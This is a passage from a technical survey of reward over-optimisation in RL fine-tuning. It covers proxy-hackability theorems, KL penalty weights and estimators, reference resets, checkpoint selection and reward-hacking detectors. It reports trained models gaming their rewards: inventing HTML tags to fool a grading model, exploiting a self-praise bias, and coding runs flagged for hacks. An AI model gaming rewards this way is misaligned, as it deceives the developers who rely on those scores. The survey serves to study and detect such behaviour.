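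Skalse and colleagues call a proxy unhackable if no change of policy can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. They prove that, across all policies, including those that act at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. Generators sample at random, so no useful but imperfect reward for them can meet this standard. But the theorem shows only that a harmful change exists, and Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. They suggest limiting either the available policies or the amount of optimisation.

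*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) requires only that the proxy correlate with the true reward under the base model, and defines reward hacking as any case where optimising such a proxy makes the policy worse than the base model, whatever the cause. In one of the paper's simulations, autonomous cars are rewarded for the average speed of traffic, which correlates with short journeys in normal driving. The trained cars block the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway speeds up while the cars behind them wait indefinitely.

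They prove a lower bound on the true gain. If c is the correlation under the base model, and s_G and s_P are the standard deviations of the gold and proxy rewards there, then

gold gain / s_G ≥ (1/c) [ proxy gain / s_P − √( (1 − c²) χ² ) ]

The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the average of π(y)/π₀(y) under the new policy π, minus 1. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so it penalises a huge increase in a rare output's probability far less.

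In the three-answer example, the bound guarantees a gold gain of 0.29 standard deviations at β = 2, and the actual gain is 0.34. At β = 1, the third answer is 198 times as likely as under the base model, which raises χ² from 0.4 to about 40. The bound becomes negative, and the gold reward is below its starting value. To use the bound, a developer would have to estimate the correlation from gold labels on the base model's outputs.

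Laidlaw and colleagues also tested χ² as a training penalty. For a language model, the median gold score over five runs was 16.94 with the best χ² penalty and 16.81 with the best KL penalty, compared with 16.37 for the base model and 9.16 after training without a penalty. The difference of 0.13 between the two penalties is smaller than the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27.

### How much optimisation the preference data can support

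All of these results take the proxy as given. Aouad and colleagues ask how much any proxy could achieve when a developer has only a limited number of human comparisons. In their model, each possible response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation σ. A response is suitable for a given prompt with probability p. The developer has M comparisons, and the policy may move at most K nats from a base model that knows nothing about the rewards. The average gain in gold reward is then at most

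σ √( 2 min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

The proof treats the two limits separately. For the KL limit, setting β to 1 in the identity used for the tilted optimum shows that, for any function f of the response,

E_π[f] ≤ D(π ‖ π₀) + log E_π₀[ e^f ]

Let f be t times the response's gold reward above the average, for some positive t. The last term is then at most t²σ²/2, because the rewards are normal. Dividing by t gives

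gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

and the right side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The data limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one gives no expected gain. The gain therefore cannot exceed the expected value of the largest of about 2pM normal draws, or zero if every draw is negative. The same calculation, with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, gives σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). Neither step depends on how the developer trains the reward model, and the bound also holds when the labels are noisy.

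With M = 100,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, log(1 + 2pM) = log 2,001 ≈ 7.6. Optimisation may be worthwhile up to about 7.6 nats, and the gain cannot exceed 3.90σ. Doubling the data raises this limit by only 0.17σ, to 4.07σ.

The real limit may be considerably lower. To show that the growth rate is achievable, Aouad and colleagues compare every pair within a small set of responses. With 100,000 comparisons, the set has 447 members, only four or five of which would suit a given prompt, so this construction falls far short of 3.90σ. Nobody can measure p directly for a real dataset, so 7.6 nats is an illustration rather than a recommended setting.

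They tested the predicted growth with the 70-billion-parameter gold model and the proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters described earlier. They added training prompts, up to 1,000 with 300 labelled pairs each, and found the highest gold reward each proxy could reach on 128 new prompts. With the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for a curve in √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M.

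A curve in log M fit almost as well, at 99.0%, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. For the larger proxies, √(log M) was more clearly the better fit. The evidence for sharply diminishing returns to data is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. The fitted curves also had two free constants, so they tested the shape of the law but not the predicted size of the gain or the role of p.

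Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n and the tilted formula, not PPO, which may need more nats to reach the same gain.

The bound levels off beyond log(1 + 2pM) nats but does not fall. In the theoretical construction, the proxy is the exact expected gold reward given the comparisons, so the average gold reward always equals the average proxy reward and over-optimisation cannot occur. Gold reward can decline only if the proxy overrates some of the outputs it scores highest, as with the third answer in the example. Limited data makes such errors more likely, but the bound does not predict how large they will be or when training will reach them.

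## Setting the KL penalty, and whether it does more than stop early

A limited set of human comparisons supports only so much movement away from the base model, and developers usually restrain that movement with a KL penalty. They have to choose the penalty's weight, β, and a way to estimate the divergence. Researchers disagree about whether the penalty is worth using. In the best-known experiment on the question, it improved the gold reward no more than stopping the run earlier would have.

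### Choosing beta

Published values of β differ by more than a factor of ten. Stiennon and colleagues used 0.05 for summaries. Liu and colleagues used 0.04 to train an image model on exact rewards and 0.01 to train it on PickScore. Fan and colleagues used 0.01 for a single prompt and 0.001 for a large set of prompts.

These numbers do not transfer between projects, because β only has meaning relative to the scale of the reward. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of its group's rewards but leaves the KL term alone, so in units of the original reward, a β of 0.04 becomes 0.04 times that standard deviation. If half the answers in a group are correct, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the penalty is 0.02 points per nat. If only one answer in 64 is correct, the penalty is 0.005 points per nat. The penalty is therefore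 weakest when the scores in a group are nearly equal, and with a learned reward, that is also when the differences are most likely to be noise.

The outcome can be very sensitive to β. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns 0, and the base model gives the correct answer one time in a million. Under the exponential tilting formula, a perfectly trained model would give the correct answer 2.2% of the time with β at 0.1 and 99.8% with β at 0.05. The same arithmetic applies if the rare answer is wrong but scored as correct. Developers therefore have to try several values of β and check the results against something other than the training score.

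A fixed β also does not fix the divergence. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they chose a target divergence instead and adjusted β after each batch:

β ← β (1 + 0.1 e), where e = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

With a target of 10 nats and a measured divergence of 12, e is 0.2 and β rises by 2%. This is the largest change the rule allows per batch, so doubling β takes about 35 batches. A target in nats is easier to reuse with a different reward than a value of β. But when the divergence is below the target, the rule lowers β, which pushes the divergence up towards the target even if the model would have been better off staying closer to the base model.

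### Estimating the divergence from samples

Training code estimates the divergence from the texts the model has just written. Let w be the base model's probability for a sampled text divided by the tuned model's probability. Three estimators are common:

K1 = −log w

K2 = ½ (log w)²

K3 = w − 1 − log w

K1 is the plain log-ratio. K3 adds w − 1, which averages to zero over the tuned model's outputs, so the average stays correct and the noise usually falls. The earlier two-output example, in which training moved the probability of A from 0.2 to 0.5, gives these values:

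| Estimator | If the model draws A | If it draws B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | 0.916 | −0.470 | 0.223 |
| K2 | 0.420 | 0.110 | 0.265 |
| K3 | 0.316 | 0.130 | 0.223 |

The true divergence is 0.223 nats. K1 and K3 both average to this value, while K2 is biased. K3 is never negative and varies much less than K1, which takes either a large positive value or a negative one. *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) also reduces the noise, by computing the divergence exactly over all possible next tokens at each position of the sampled text.

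K3 is a good choice for plotting the divergence during a run. But training needs the gradient of the divergence, and an estimator with the right average can still have the wrong gradient.

### Right estimate, wrong gradient

Training changes both the estimate for a given text and how often the model writes that text. The gradient of the average estimate K therefore has two parts:

∇E[K] = E[∇K] + E[K ∇log π]

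Subtracting the estimate from the reward, as the original PPO recipe does, computes only the second part, while adding it to the loss and differentiating it, as GRPO does, computes only the first. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) points out that several popular open-source projects differentiate the estimate in the loss and so do not get the intended gradient.

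In the two-output example it is possible to work out what each choice does. A positive number in this table means that the penalty pulls the probability of A back down towards 0.2, as it should:

| Estimator and place | Gradient when A has probability 0.5 | Gradient when A has probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| True gradient | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| K1 in the reward | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | 0 |
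| K2 in the loss | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| K3 in the reward | 0.05 | −0.38 |
| K3 in the loss | 0.30 | 0.70 |

When K1 is used in the loss, its gradient averages to zero, so it adds noise without restraining the model. K3 in the reward eventually pushes the model the wrong way. Once B has become rare, K3 is very large for B because w is 8 there. Training then teaches the model to avoid B, even though B is the output the base model produced most often. K2 is a biased estimator, but it has the correct gradient when used in the loss.

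K3 in the loss, the usual GRPO arrangement, restrains the model, but Tang and Munos show that it does so by minimising the divergence in the opposite direction, D(π₀ ‖ π). The best policy under that penalty is

π(y) = β π₀(y) / (λ − r(y))

where λ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This can be much worse at holding back a rare output with a mistakenly high score. In the three-answer example from the previous section, with β at 2, the ordinary penalty leaves the harmful third answer with a probability of 1.7%. The reversed penalty leaves it with 65%. The reversed divergence mainly charges the model for neglecting outputs that the base model liked, and charges little for adopting one that it almost never produced.

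The choice also matters in real training. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics with four values of β. K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every value, and K1 in the loss made training unstable at several. Training was stable with K1 in the reward and with K3 in the loss, but K1 in the reward gave better models. With β at 0.05, its average relative advantage over K3 in the loss for Qwen was 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training subject. For Llama, the advantage was 16% on mathematics and 4% on science.

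Tang and Munos saw less difference between a correct gradient and K3 in the loss when the model stayed close to its starting point. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics with a β of 0.001, and both methods gave similar reward at each level of KL. The two directions of the divergence are nearly equal when the models are similar. When they trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, the two models started much further apart, and K3 in the loss did little to reduce the intended divergence.

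In a language model, an early token affects which later tokens the model writes and how far those diverge from the base model. A loss that handles each token separately leaves this effect out of the gradient, even if it uses K2. Fan and colleagues' shortcut for image models leaves out the same part. For language models, subtracting K1 from the reward is the simplest way to get the whole gradient, provided that each token's advantage includes the KL terms of the tokens after it.

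### Evidence that the penalty only stops training early

To test the penalty, Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a reward model of the same size, using several values of β. When they plotted gold reward against KL divergence, runs with and without a penalty followed the same curve, but those with a penalty stopped partway along it. Gao and colleagues therefore describe the penalty's effect on the gold reward as "akin to early stopping".

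The penalty raised the proxy reward at any given KL divergence without raising the gold reward. Gao and colleagues concluded that it only widened the gap between the two rewards, and they left it out of all their other runs.

If this holds generally, a developer who can measure quality at several checkpoints should drop the penalty and keep the best checkpoint. But the sweep covered only one policy size and one reward model size, with mostly default PPO settings, and Gao and colleagues saw signs that the result was sensitive to such settings. PPO's clipping also slowed the growth of the KL divergence in every run. They observed that clipping seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty, but could not say why.

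Lambert takes the opposite view, that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL distance but may need more training steps to reach that distance. Gao's sweep contradicts this. Tang and Munos found that a larger β gave the same training reward at a lower divergence, but this doesn't necessarily support Lambert, because Gao's team saw the same effect in their runs with no improvement in the gold reward.

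### Evidence from image models

In their work on DPOK, Fan and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion on the prompt "A green colored rabbit" with and without the KL penalty, then scored 50 images from each model. The model trained with the penalty did well on both ImageReward, the training reward, and a separate aesthetic score. Some images from the model trained without it had over-saturated colours and unnatural shapes. The test covers one prompt and one value of β, and it does not show whether an earlier checkpoint of the unpenalised run would have looked as good.

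A KL penalty is not necessary for a high reward. Black and colleagues' DDPO, which had no KL penalty, scored higher than DPOK, although with a much higher learning rate.

The Flow-GRPO experiments are larger. Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three rewards, with and without a penalty. On GenEval, a rule gives partial credit for nearly the right number of objects and further credit for colour and position. For text rendering, the reward is the share of characters that need no correction. The third reward was PickScore. They then measured image quality on DrawBench, a separate collection of varied prompts. DeQA, in the fourth column, is a model that looks for distortion and damaged texture:

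| Training run | Score on the trained task | Aesthetic score | DeQA | ImageReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 | 22.34 |
| GenEval, no penalty | 0.95 | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 | 21.16 |
| GenEval, penalty | 0.95 | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 | 22.37 |
| Text rendering, no penalty | 0.93 | 5.13 | 3.66 | 0.58 | 21.79 |
| Text rendering, penalty | 0.92 | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 | 22.44 |
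| PickScore, no penalty | 23.41 | 6.15 | 4.16 | 1.24 | 23.56 |
| PickScore, penalty | 23.31 | 5.92 | 4.22 | 1.28 | 23.53 |

The base model scored 0.63 on GenEval, 0.59 on text rendering and 21.72 on the PickScore test prompts. Some GenEval categories improved more than the overall score, with position rising from 0.24 to 0.99 and counting from 0.50 to 0.95.

With the two exact rewards, the penalty barely reduced task performance and prevented most of the damage. With PickScore, the two models score almost the same in the quality columns, perhaps because PickScore overlaps with the scorers used to check it, but the penalty preserved variety. Without it, different random seeds gave nearly identical pictures in a single style. Liu and colleagues show this with sample images but do not measure it. They also say that some prompts still led to reward hacking with the penalty.

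They conclude that the penalty is "not empirically equivalent to early stopping", because the penalised runs reached the same reward as the unpenalised runs after more training, and kept their image quality.

### Do these results conflict?

Much of the apparent conflict arises because Gao and colleagues compared models at equal KL, while Liu and colleagues compared them at equal reward, after different amounts of training. Liu and colleagues' table also includes only one checkpoint per run. An unpenalised model may have deteriorated only after it first reached 0.95 on GenEval, in which case stopping there would also have worked. Scoring the unpenalised run at that checkpoint, and again when its KL matches the penalised run's final KL, would show whether the penalty does more than stop training early.

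The two studies also measured different kinds of damage. Gao's team measured only a fall in the gold reward, which their proxy was trained to imitate. The GenEval rule is accurate for what it checks, but it doesn't check sharpness, colour or variety. Many different models can score 0.95 on it, some with ruined textures and some without, and a KL penalty favours the ones closest to the base model. Early stopping doesn't favour those models, because it limits useful and useless changes alike.

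This suggests one explanation that would fit both sets of results. Policy-gradient training is noisy, and some of the movement it causes has nothing to do with the reward. A penalty discourages that movement, so the model gets more reward per nat of KL, as Gao's team observed. Much of that extra reward may come from the scorer's errors if the scorer is a flawed reward model, but if it is an exact rule for part of the goal, the gain on that part is real and the rest of the model's behaviour is better preserved. No experiment has tested this explanation directly, and it would not account for DPOK's result, which used a learned reward.

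### Comparing the penalty with early stopping

The closest direct test comes from Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained Qwen 2.5 models to follow instructions, using reward models built from GPT-4.1 Nano's preferences, and applied early stopping to every run, with or without a penalty. If the penalty did no more than stop training early, it should have added nothing. These are the percentages of comparisons with a reference response that each model won, with GPT-4.1 Nano as the judge:

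| | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8 | 20.6 | 26.3 |
| Early stopping only | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 |
| Early stopping and KL penalty | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 |

The penalty helped at every size. For the smallest model, early stopping without it produced no improvement at all over the starting point.

This is good evidence that the KL penalty is not strictly equivalent to early stopping, with some reservations. Ackermann and colleagues searched for the best β at each size, which gave the penalised runs an extra setting to tune. They stopped runs based on win rate on the training prompts, which may not pick the best checkpoint for new prompts. The table also does not compare models at equal KL, so it does not show that Gao's curves would have separated. Finally, the algorithm made only one update per batch, so clipping had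 no effect, whereas in Gao's runs clipping already limited how far the policy moved, so the penalty may have had less effect there.

Two models can be equally far from the base model in KL divergence and differ in quality, at least when different methods produced them. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) compared KL penalties of various strengths with a method that keeps the policy to the kind of responses the reward model learned from. With the KL penalties, the gold reward rose reliably only while the policy stayed near its starting point, whereas the other method avoided over-optimisation at larger divergences.

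### The case against the penalty

The simplest objection to the KL penalty is that it does not address the cause of over-optimisation, which is a wrong reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that maximising a wrong reward within a smaller distance of the base model is still maximising the wrong thing, and that correcting the reward addresses the problem more directly.

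The penalty also slows learning. Flow-GRPO needed longer training with it, and Shah and colleagues got lower accuracy as they raised β. It can also block discoveries. In the example of the one-in-a-million answer, a slightly larger β keeps the model from adopting a correct solution it rarely finds. Long reasoning makes this worse. If the code sums the penalty over tokens, a change of only 0.01 nats per token adds up to 100 nats over 10,000 tokens. Even with β at 0.01, that would cancel the 1-point reward for a correct answer.

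For these reasons, many developers of reasoning models have dropped the KL penalty. The Wasserstein paper cites DAPO, ByteDance's variant of GRPO, whose developers argue that there is no need to suppress a large divergence from the reference model when it supports better reasoning. It also cites Hu and colleagues, who found that plain PPO with rule-based rewards kept improving without a KL term. Ackermann and colleagues list GLM-4.5 and Olmo among the models trained without the penalty, and note that the Kimi team kept it for stability.

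Their own experiments suggest that the type of reward decides whether this is safe. They trained two Qwen 2.5 models on school-level word problems. Some runs used a rule that checked the answer and its format. Others replaced the answer check with a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, which saw the correct answer and graded the response from 1 to 5. Accuracy on test problems, in percent, was as follows:

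| Model and reward | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion, rule | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 |
| 1.5 billion, rule | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 |
| 0.5 billion, judge | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 |
| 1.5 billion, judge | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 |

With the rule, the penalty held the smaller model back and made no real difference to the larger one. With the judge, the larger model's accuracy collapsed to 1.9% without a penalty. The researchers saw unpenalised models add surplus brackets and invented HTML tags, which fooled the judge. (The difference for the smaller model with a judge is within the variation between random seeds.)

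The KL penalty can still be necessary when the reward is exact. The GenEval and text-rendering rewards were rule-based, but removing the penalty damaged the images because the rules left out most of what makes a picture good. An answer checker for mathematics leaves out much less of what its users want.

The penalty can also help for reasons unrelated to the reward. Large training systems often run asynchronously, with some machines generating text from an older copy of the model while others update it. Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on a number puzzle, using text generated by copies 5, 10 or 20 updates behind. Training was unstable without a penalty, but a β of only 0.005 stabilised it, provided that K1 was used in the reward or K3 in the loss.

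One compromise is GARDO, which applies the KL penalty selectively. Another option is to keep the penalty but update the reference model during training.

### Resetting the reference model

A reference reset replaces the base model in the KL term with a copy of the current policy. ProRL, a 2025 method, introduced resets for long reasoning runs because the KL term can grow until it dominates the reward and progress stalls. Ackermann and colleagues reset at fixed intervals instead of waiting for a stall.

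In theory, resets only weaken the penalty. If each stage runs until it reaches its optimum, it multiplies every output's probability by exp(r/β), up to a constant. After i stages the result is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp( i r(y)/β )

which is the optimum for a single run with β divided by i. Ten stages with β at 0.5 should end in the same place as one run with β at 0.05.

Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts, using an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. None of the fixed penalties they tried matched the gold reward they got with resets. The final model trained with resets won 78.1% of comparisons with reference summaries, against 62.2% for the best fixed penalty. Resets also helped a larger Pythia model (76.4% against 68.5%) and a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model (70.2% against 54.1%), but not a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model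 (82.0% against 82.5%).

They attribute the gain to the late part of each stage. After the reward levels off, the gradients shrink and the policy settles where small changes to its parameters affect the reward less. The proxy reward model also becomes more accurate on the policy's current outputs, which helps the next stage. Getting this gain requires training well past the point where the reward stops rising, which takes many more updates.

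The advantage did not carry over to their instruction-following experiments. With early stopping in every run, resets won 17.4%, 27.1% and 49.2% of comparisons at the three model sizes, while a fixed penalty won 16.9%, 27.6% and 52.8%. Resets also remove the fixed penalty's main safeguard. After each reset, the penalty no longer counts the distance already covered, so after enough resets the model can end up as far from the base model as if there had been no penalty.

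## Detecting over-optimisation during a run and choosing a checkpoint

Developers have to look for the peak in output quality using measurements that training did not optimise, because neither a KL penalty nor a steady rise in proxy reward shows whether further training has begun to make the outputs worse. They also need to save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training so that they can return to the one nearest the peak.

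### Testing the reward before training

Best-of-n sampling can preview how a reward will behave with little compute, since Gao and colleagues found that proxy and gold reward are related in much the same way under best-of-n and PPO. A developer can draw 256 outputs for each of a few hundred prompts, score them once, and pick the highest-scoring of the first 4, the first 16, the first 64 and all 256. The corresponding KL divergences are about 0.6, 1.8, 3.2 and 4.5 nats. People then compare the selected outputs with random outputs from the base model, without knowing which is which.

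If people like the highest-reward sample out of 256 less than the highest-reward sample out of 16, the reward needs repair before training. Reading the top outputs often shows why, for example because they are all very long. A good result is weaker evidence that the reward is sound, because reinforcement learning can move the model much further from its starting point than the KL divergence of about 4.5 nats that best-of-256 sampling reaches.

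### What to log during the run

Once training starts, the developer should regularly generate outputs for a fixed set of prompts kept out of training, using the sampler that users will get. Each measurement catches some problems and misses others:

| Measurement | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | A broken run, in which the score falls or jumps | Any damage that the scorer does not penalise |
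| KL divergence | Unusually fast or large movement | Whether the movement helped |
| Output length | Padding, or answers that stop short | Flaws unrelated to length |
| Diversity for a single prompt | Near-identical outputs | The quality of each output |
| At least two held-out scorers | Damage to the qualities they measure | Flaws they share with the proxy |
| Blind human comparisons | Faults that raters can see in the time they have | Convincing errors, and repetition across prompts |

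Asking raters more than one question helps. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* asked them about text accuracy and visual quality separately, so a gain in one could not hide damage to the other. Tasks with known answers also need a correctness check, because raters in Wen and colleagues' study approved more wrong answers after the model was trained.

Human comparisons are too expensive to run at every checkpoint. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) spaces its checks by reward instead of by time. It examines a new checkpoint whenever the reward has risen by at least 0.05 since the last check, and always includes the checkpoint with the highest reward. This puts more checks where the model is changing quickly, as long as the run saves checkpoints often enough. Its experiments saved one every 2 to 10 steps, and more often on tasks where training converged suddenly.

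Developers should also inspect individual failures. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) examined 205 failures of one of their best image models. They found two recurring faults, unrequested garbled text and photorealism where the prompt had asked for another style. A developer who finds such a fault can count how often it occurs at earlier checkpoints and add the count to the log.

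### Limits of held-out scorers

A held-out scorer trained on similar data can make the same errors as the proxy. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the image generator Janus-Pro-1B on several rewards and tracked eight scores. Training on the human preference score HPS also raised the aesthetic score, but measures of how well the images matched their prompts fell. A developer who trained on HPS and held out only the aesthetic predictor, which also relies on CLIP, would have seen both scores rise and missed the decline in prompt matching.

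Every reward they tried, including a combination of two, also led to distorted objects and duplicated limbs. To find out whether existing scorers could detect this, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each with one clean picture and one that people had marked as containing such artefacts. A scorer that guessed would prefer the clean picture half the time:

| Scorer | Preferred the clean image (ties count as half) |
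|---|---|
| ImageReward | 68% |
| UnifiedReward | 65% |
| Object detector (Grounding DINO) | 58% |
| HPS | 53% |
| DeQA | 51% |
| Aesthetic score | 42% |
| Hong and colleagues' own artefact detector | 80% |

DeQA revealed the damaged textures in Liu and colleagues' unpenalised runs, so a scorer can detect one kind of damage well and still be useless for another. The purpose-built detector did best, but the team had tuned its instructions on about 200 images of the same kind, so it may do less well on another generator's mistakes.

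Language-model judges have the same weakness. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a judge to which they had added a known bias, such as a 0.5-point bonus for answers containing self-praise. The model trained with that bonus scored 23.7 on IFBench, a test of following instructions, against 33.3 for a model trained without it. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, the model trained with the bonus scored higher, 10.5 against 8.5, so a developer who used only Arena-Hard as a held-out test would have chosen it. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge happens to favour what the model had learned to do.

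The two held-out scorers should therefore differ from the proxy and from each other in both training data and design. They are also worth testing in advance on pairs with known damage, as Hong and colleagues did.

### Choosing among five checkpoints

Suppose a run produces this log (the numbers are invented). Scorer A was trained on the same kind of comparisons as the proxy, and scorer B on different data. The last column comes from 400 blind comparisons per checkpoint, each on a different prompt.

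| Step | Proxy reward | KL (nats) | Words per answer | Diversity | Scorer A | Scorer B | Preferred to the base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.8 | 1 | 120 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 55% |
| 200 | 1.4 | 6 | 128 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 61% |
| 300 | 1.9 | 13 | 139 | 0.37 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 65% |
| 400 | 2.3 | 23 | 171 | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 60% |
| 500 | 2.6 | 36 | 214 | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 51% |

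The proxy and scorer A both give their highest scores at step 500, where people no longer prefer the tuned model to the base model. Scorer B stops rising at step 300 but never falls, so on its own it would suggest only that further training brings no benefit. Answers get much longer and less varied after step 300, which is a good reason to examine those later checkpoints closely.

Human preference peaks at step 300, but each percentage has a margin of error of about 5 points. That is enough to reject step 500 and not enough to separate step 300 from its neighbours. The better test is to show people outputs from two checkpoints side by side. To tell a true preference of 55% from 50%, the number of comparisons needed is

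n = ( 1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45) )² / 0.05² ≈ 780

The 1.96 limits the chance of seeing a difference where there is none to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Detecting a true preference of 60% takes about 190 comparisons, while detecting one of 52% takes about 4,900. With 385 comparisons the margin of error is 5 points, but the test would detect a true preference of 55% only about half the time. These figures apply when each comparison uses a different prompt, because repeated judgements on a few prompts carry less information.

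If step 300 wins 440 of 800 comparisons against step 200 and 440 of 800 against step 400, the developer should choose step 300. The full evaluation takes 3,600 comparisons, or 60 hours at a minute each. If steps 200 and 300 had tied, step 200 would be the safer choice, because it has moved less from the starting model and so has had less opportunity for unmeasured damage.

The 65% figure is probably a little too high, because picking the highest of several noisy results tends to select one that is high partly by chance. If people truly preferred all five checkpoints to the base model 60% of the time, the highest of the five measured rates would average about 63%. An unbiased estimate needs new prompts and new comparisons.

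### How published studies chose

Black and colleagues chose the checkpoints for their sample pictures by eye, taking the last one before visible decline. This works when a picture of an animal degrades into noise, but it is less reliable for detecting a gradual loss of variety. A person who knows the order of the checkpoints may also see decline where they expect it.

Ban and colleagues saved five checkpoints from each run, had Gemini 3.5 Flash compare each with the base model on 1,000 validation prompts, and kept the best. GPT-5.4 then judged the same comparisons. The two judges sometimes disagreed about whether training had helped. When the team tuned the image model FLUX.2 on a human-preference reward alone, Gemini chose the tuned model over the base model in 51% of comparisons and GPT-5.4 did so in 42%. For one run with another model, Ideogram 4, the figures were 40% and 58%.

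Finally, Ban and colleagues entered their chosen models in a public leaderboard where users vote without knowing which model made each image. Their final FLUX.2 model gained 69 Elo points over the base model, which implies that people would prefer it about 60% of the time. The figure had been 66% with Gemini as the judge, which was also used to pick the checkpoints, and 57% with GPT-5.4. This is the strongest of the selection procedures described here, because the final test used neither the training reward nor the judge that picked the checkpoints.

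A fixed stopping rule takes less work. In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose stopping a run when a held-out score falls twice in a row and keeping the best checkpoint. In their tests, this rule caught 99% of the over-optimised runs and stopped only 1.5% of the healthy ones. A rule that stopped runs when the training loss levelled off caught 38%. But the runs were simulated, and the held-out score fell after a clear peak in the over-optimised runs and kept improving in the healthy ones.

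If quality has really plateaued, noise alone would often trigger the rule. Three equally good checkpoints score in falling order one time in six, and among six such checkpoints the chance of two consecutive falls somewhere is slightly better than even. The rule also can't detect over-optimisation if the held-out scorer shares the proxy's flaw.

*Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that chooses checkpoints using only the training logs. The method may help with noisy runs, but Moya and colleagues' proof implies that it cannot detect a wrong reward.

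### Automatic detectors

Several groups have built detectors that look directly for reward hacking. The simplest is a language model that reads a transcript and estimates the probability that it contains a hack. Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) tested six models this way in *RH-Detect*. Wang and colleagues built an agent that searches a whole training log for the step at which hacking began, using the prompts, outputs and scores but no information about the bias that the researchers added. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) describes a detector that uses a model's internal activity instead of its text. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, combined six statistical detectors, some of which require the true reward.

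| Detector | Test material | Source of the labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite (Quan and colleagues) | 5,021 transcripts | People, language models or rules, depending on the dataset | 93% accuracy, 2.2% false positives |
| GPT-5 Nano (Quan and colleagues) | The same transcripts | The same | 75% accuracy, 35% false positives |
| Log-searching agent (Wang and colleagues) | Six training runs | Thresholds based on the known bias | No misses, 20 steps off on average |
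| Monitor that samples 16 fixed steps (Wang and colleagues) | The same six runs | The same | Missed three runs |
| Internal-activity detector (*Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*) | Responses from an updated model | Rules | Caught every hack, 14 false positives |
| Six statistical detectors (Shihab and colleagues) | 2,156 episodes of games and simulated control tasks | Three human experts | 78% precision, 82% recall |

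Of these studies, only Shihab's used labels that came entirely from people, and it did not cover text or image generators. Wang's test included no clean runs, so its false-alarm rate is unknown. Some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels, since a language-model judge found exploit-related reasoning in 10 of the internal-activity detector's 14 false positives.

Even a low false-positive rate is a problem when hacking is rare. If 100 of 10,000 outputs contain a hack, a false-positive rate of 2.2% produces about 218 false alarms. Even if the detector caught every hack, more than two thirds of its flags would be wrong. A rise in the share of flagged outputs during a run is more informative than any single flag. Detection is also harder when agents use tools over many turns. The four strongest models with complete results lost 11 to 16 points of accuracy in that setting.

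The measured rate of hacking also depends heavily on how a hack is defined. *EvilGenie* (2025) notes that on Anthropic's coding tests, Claude Sonnet 4 failed the hidden tests 5% of the time but triggered Anthropic's classifier 14% of the time. It adds that Anthropic published no data on the accuracy of either method. In *EvilGenie*'s own tests, GPT-5 flagged 4.5% of Claude Sonnet 4's runs under a strict definition and 25.3% when heuristic solutions also counted as hacks.

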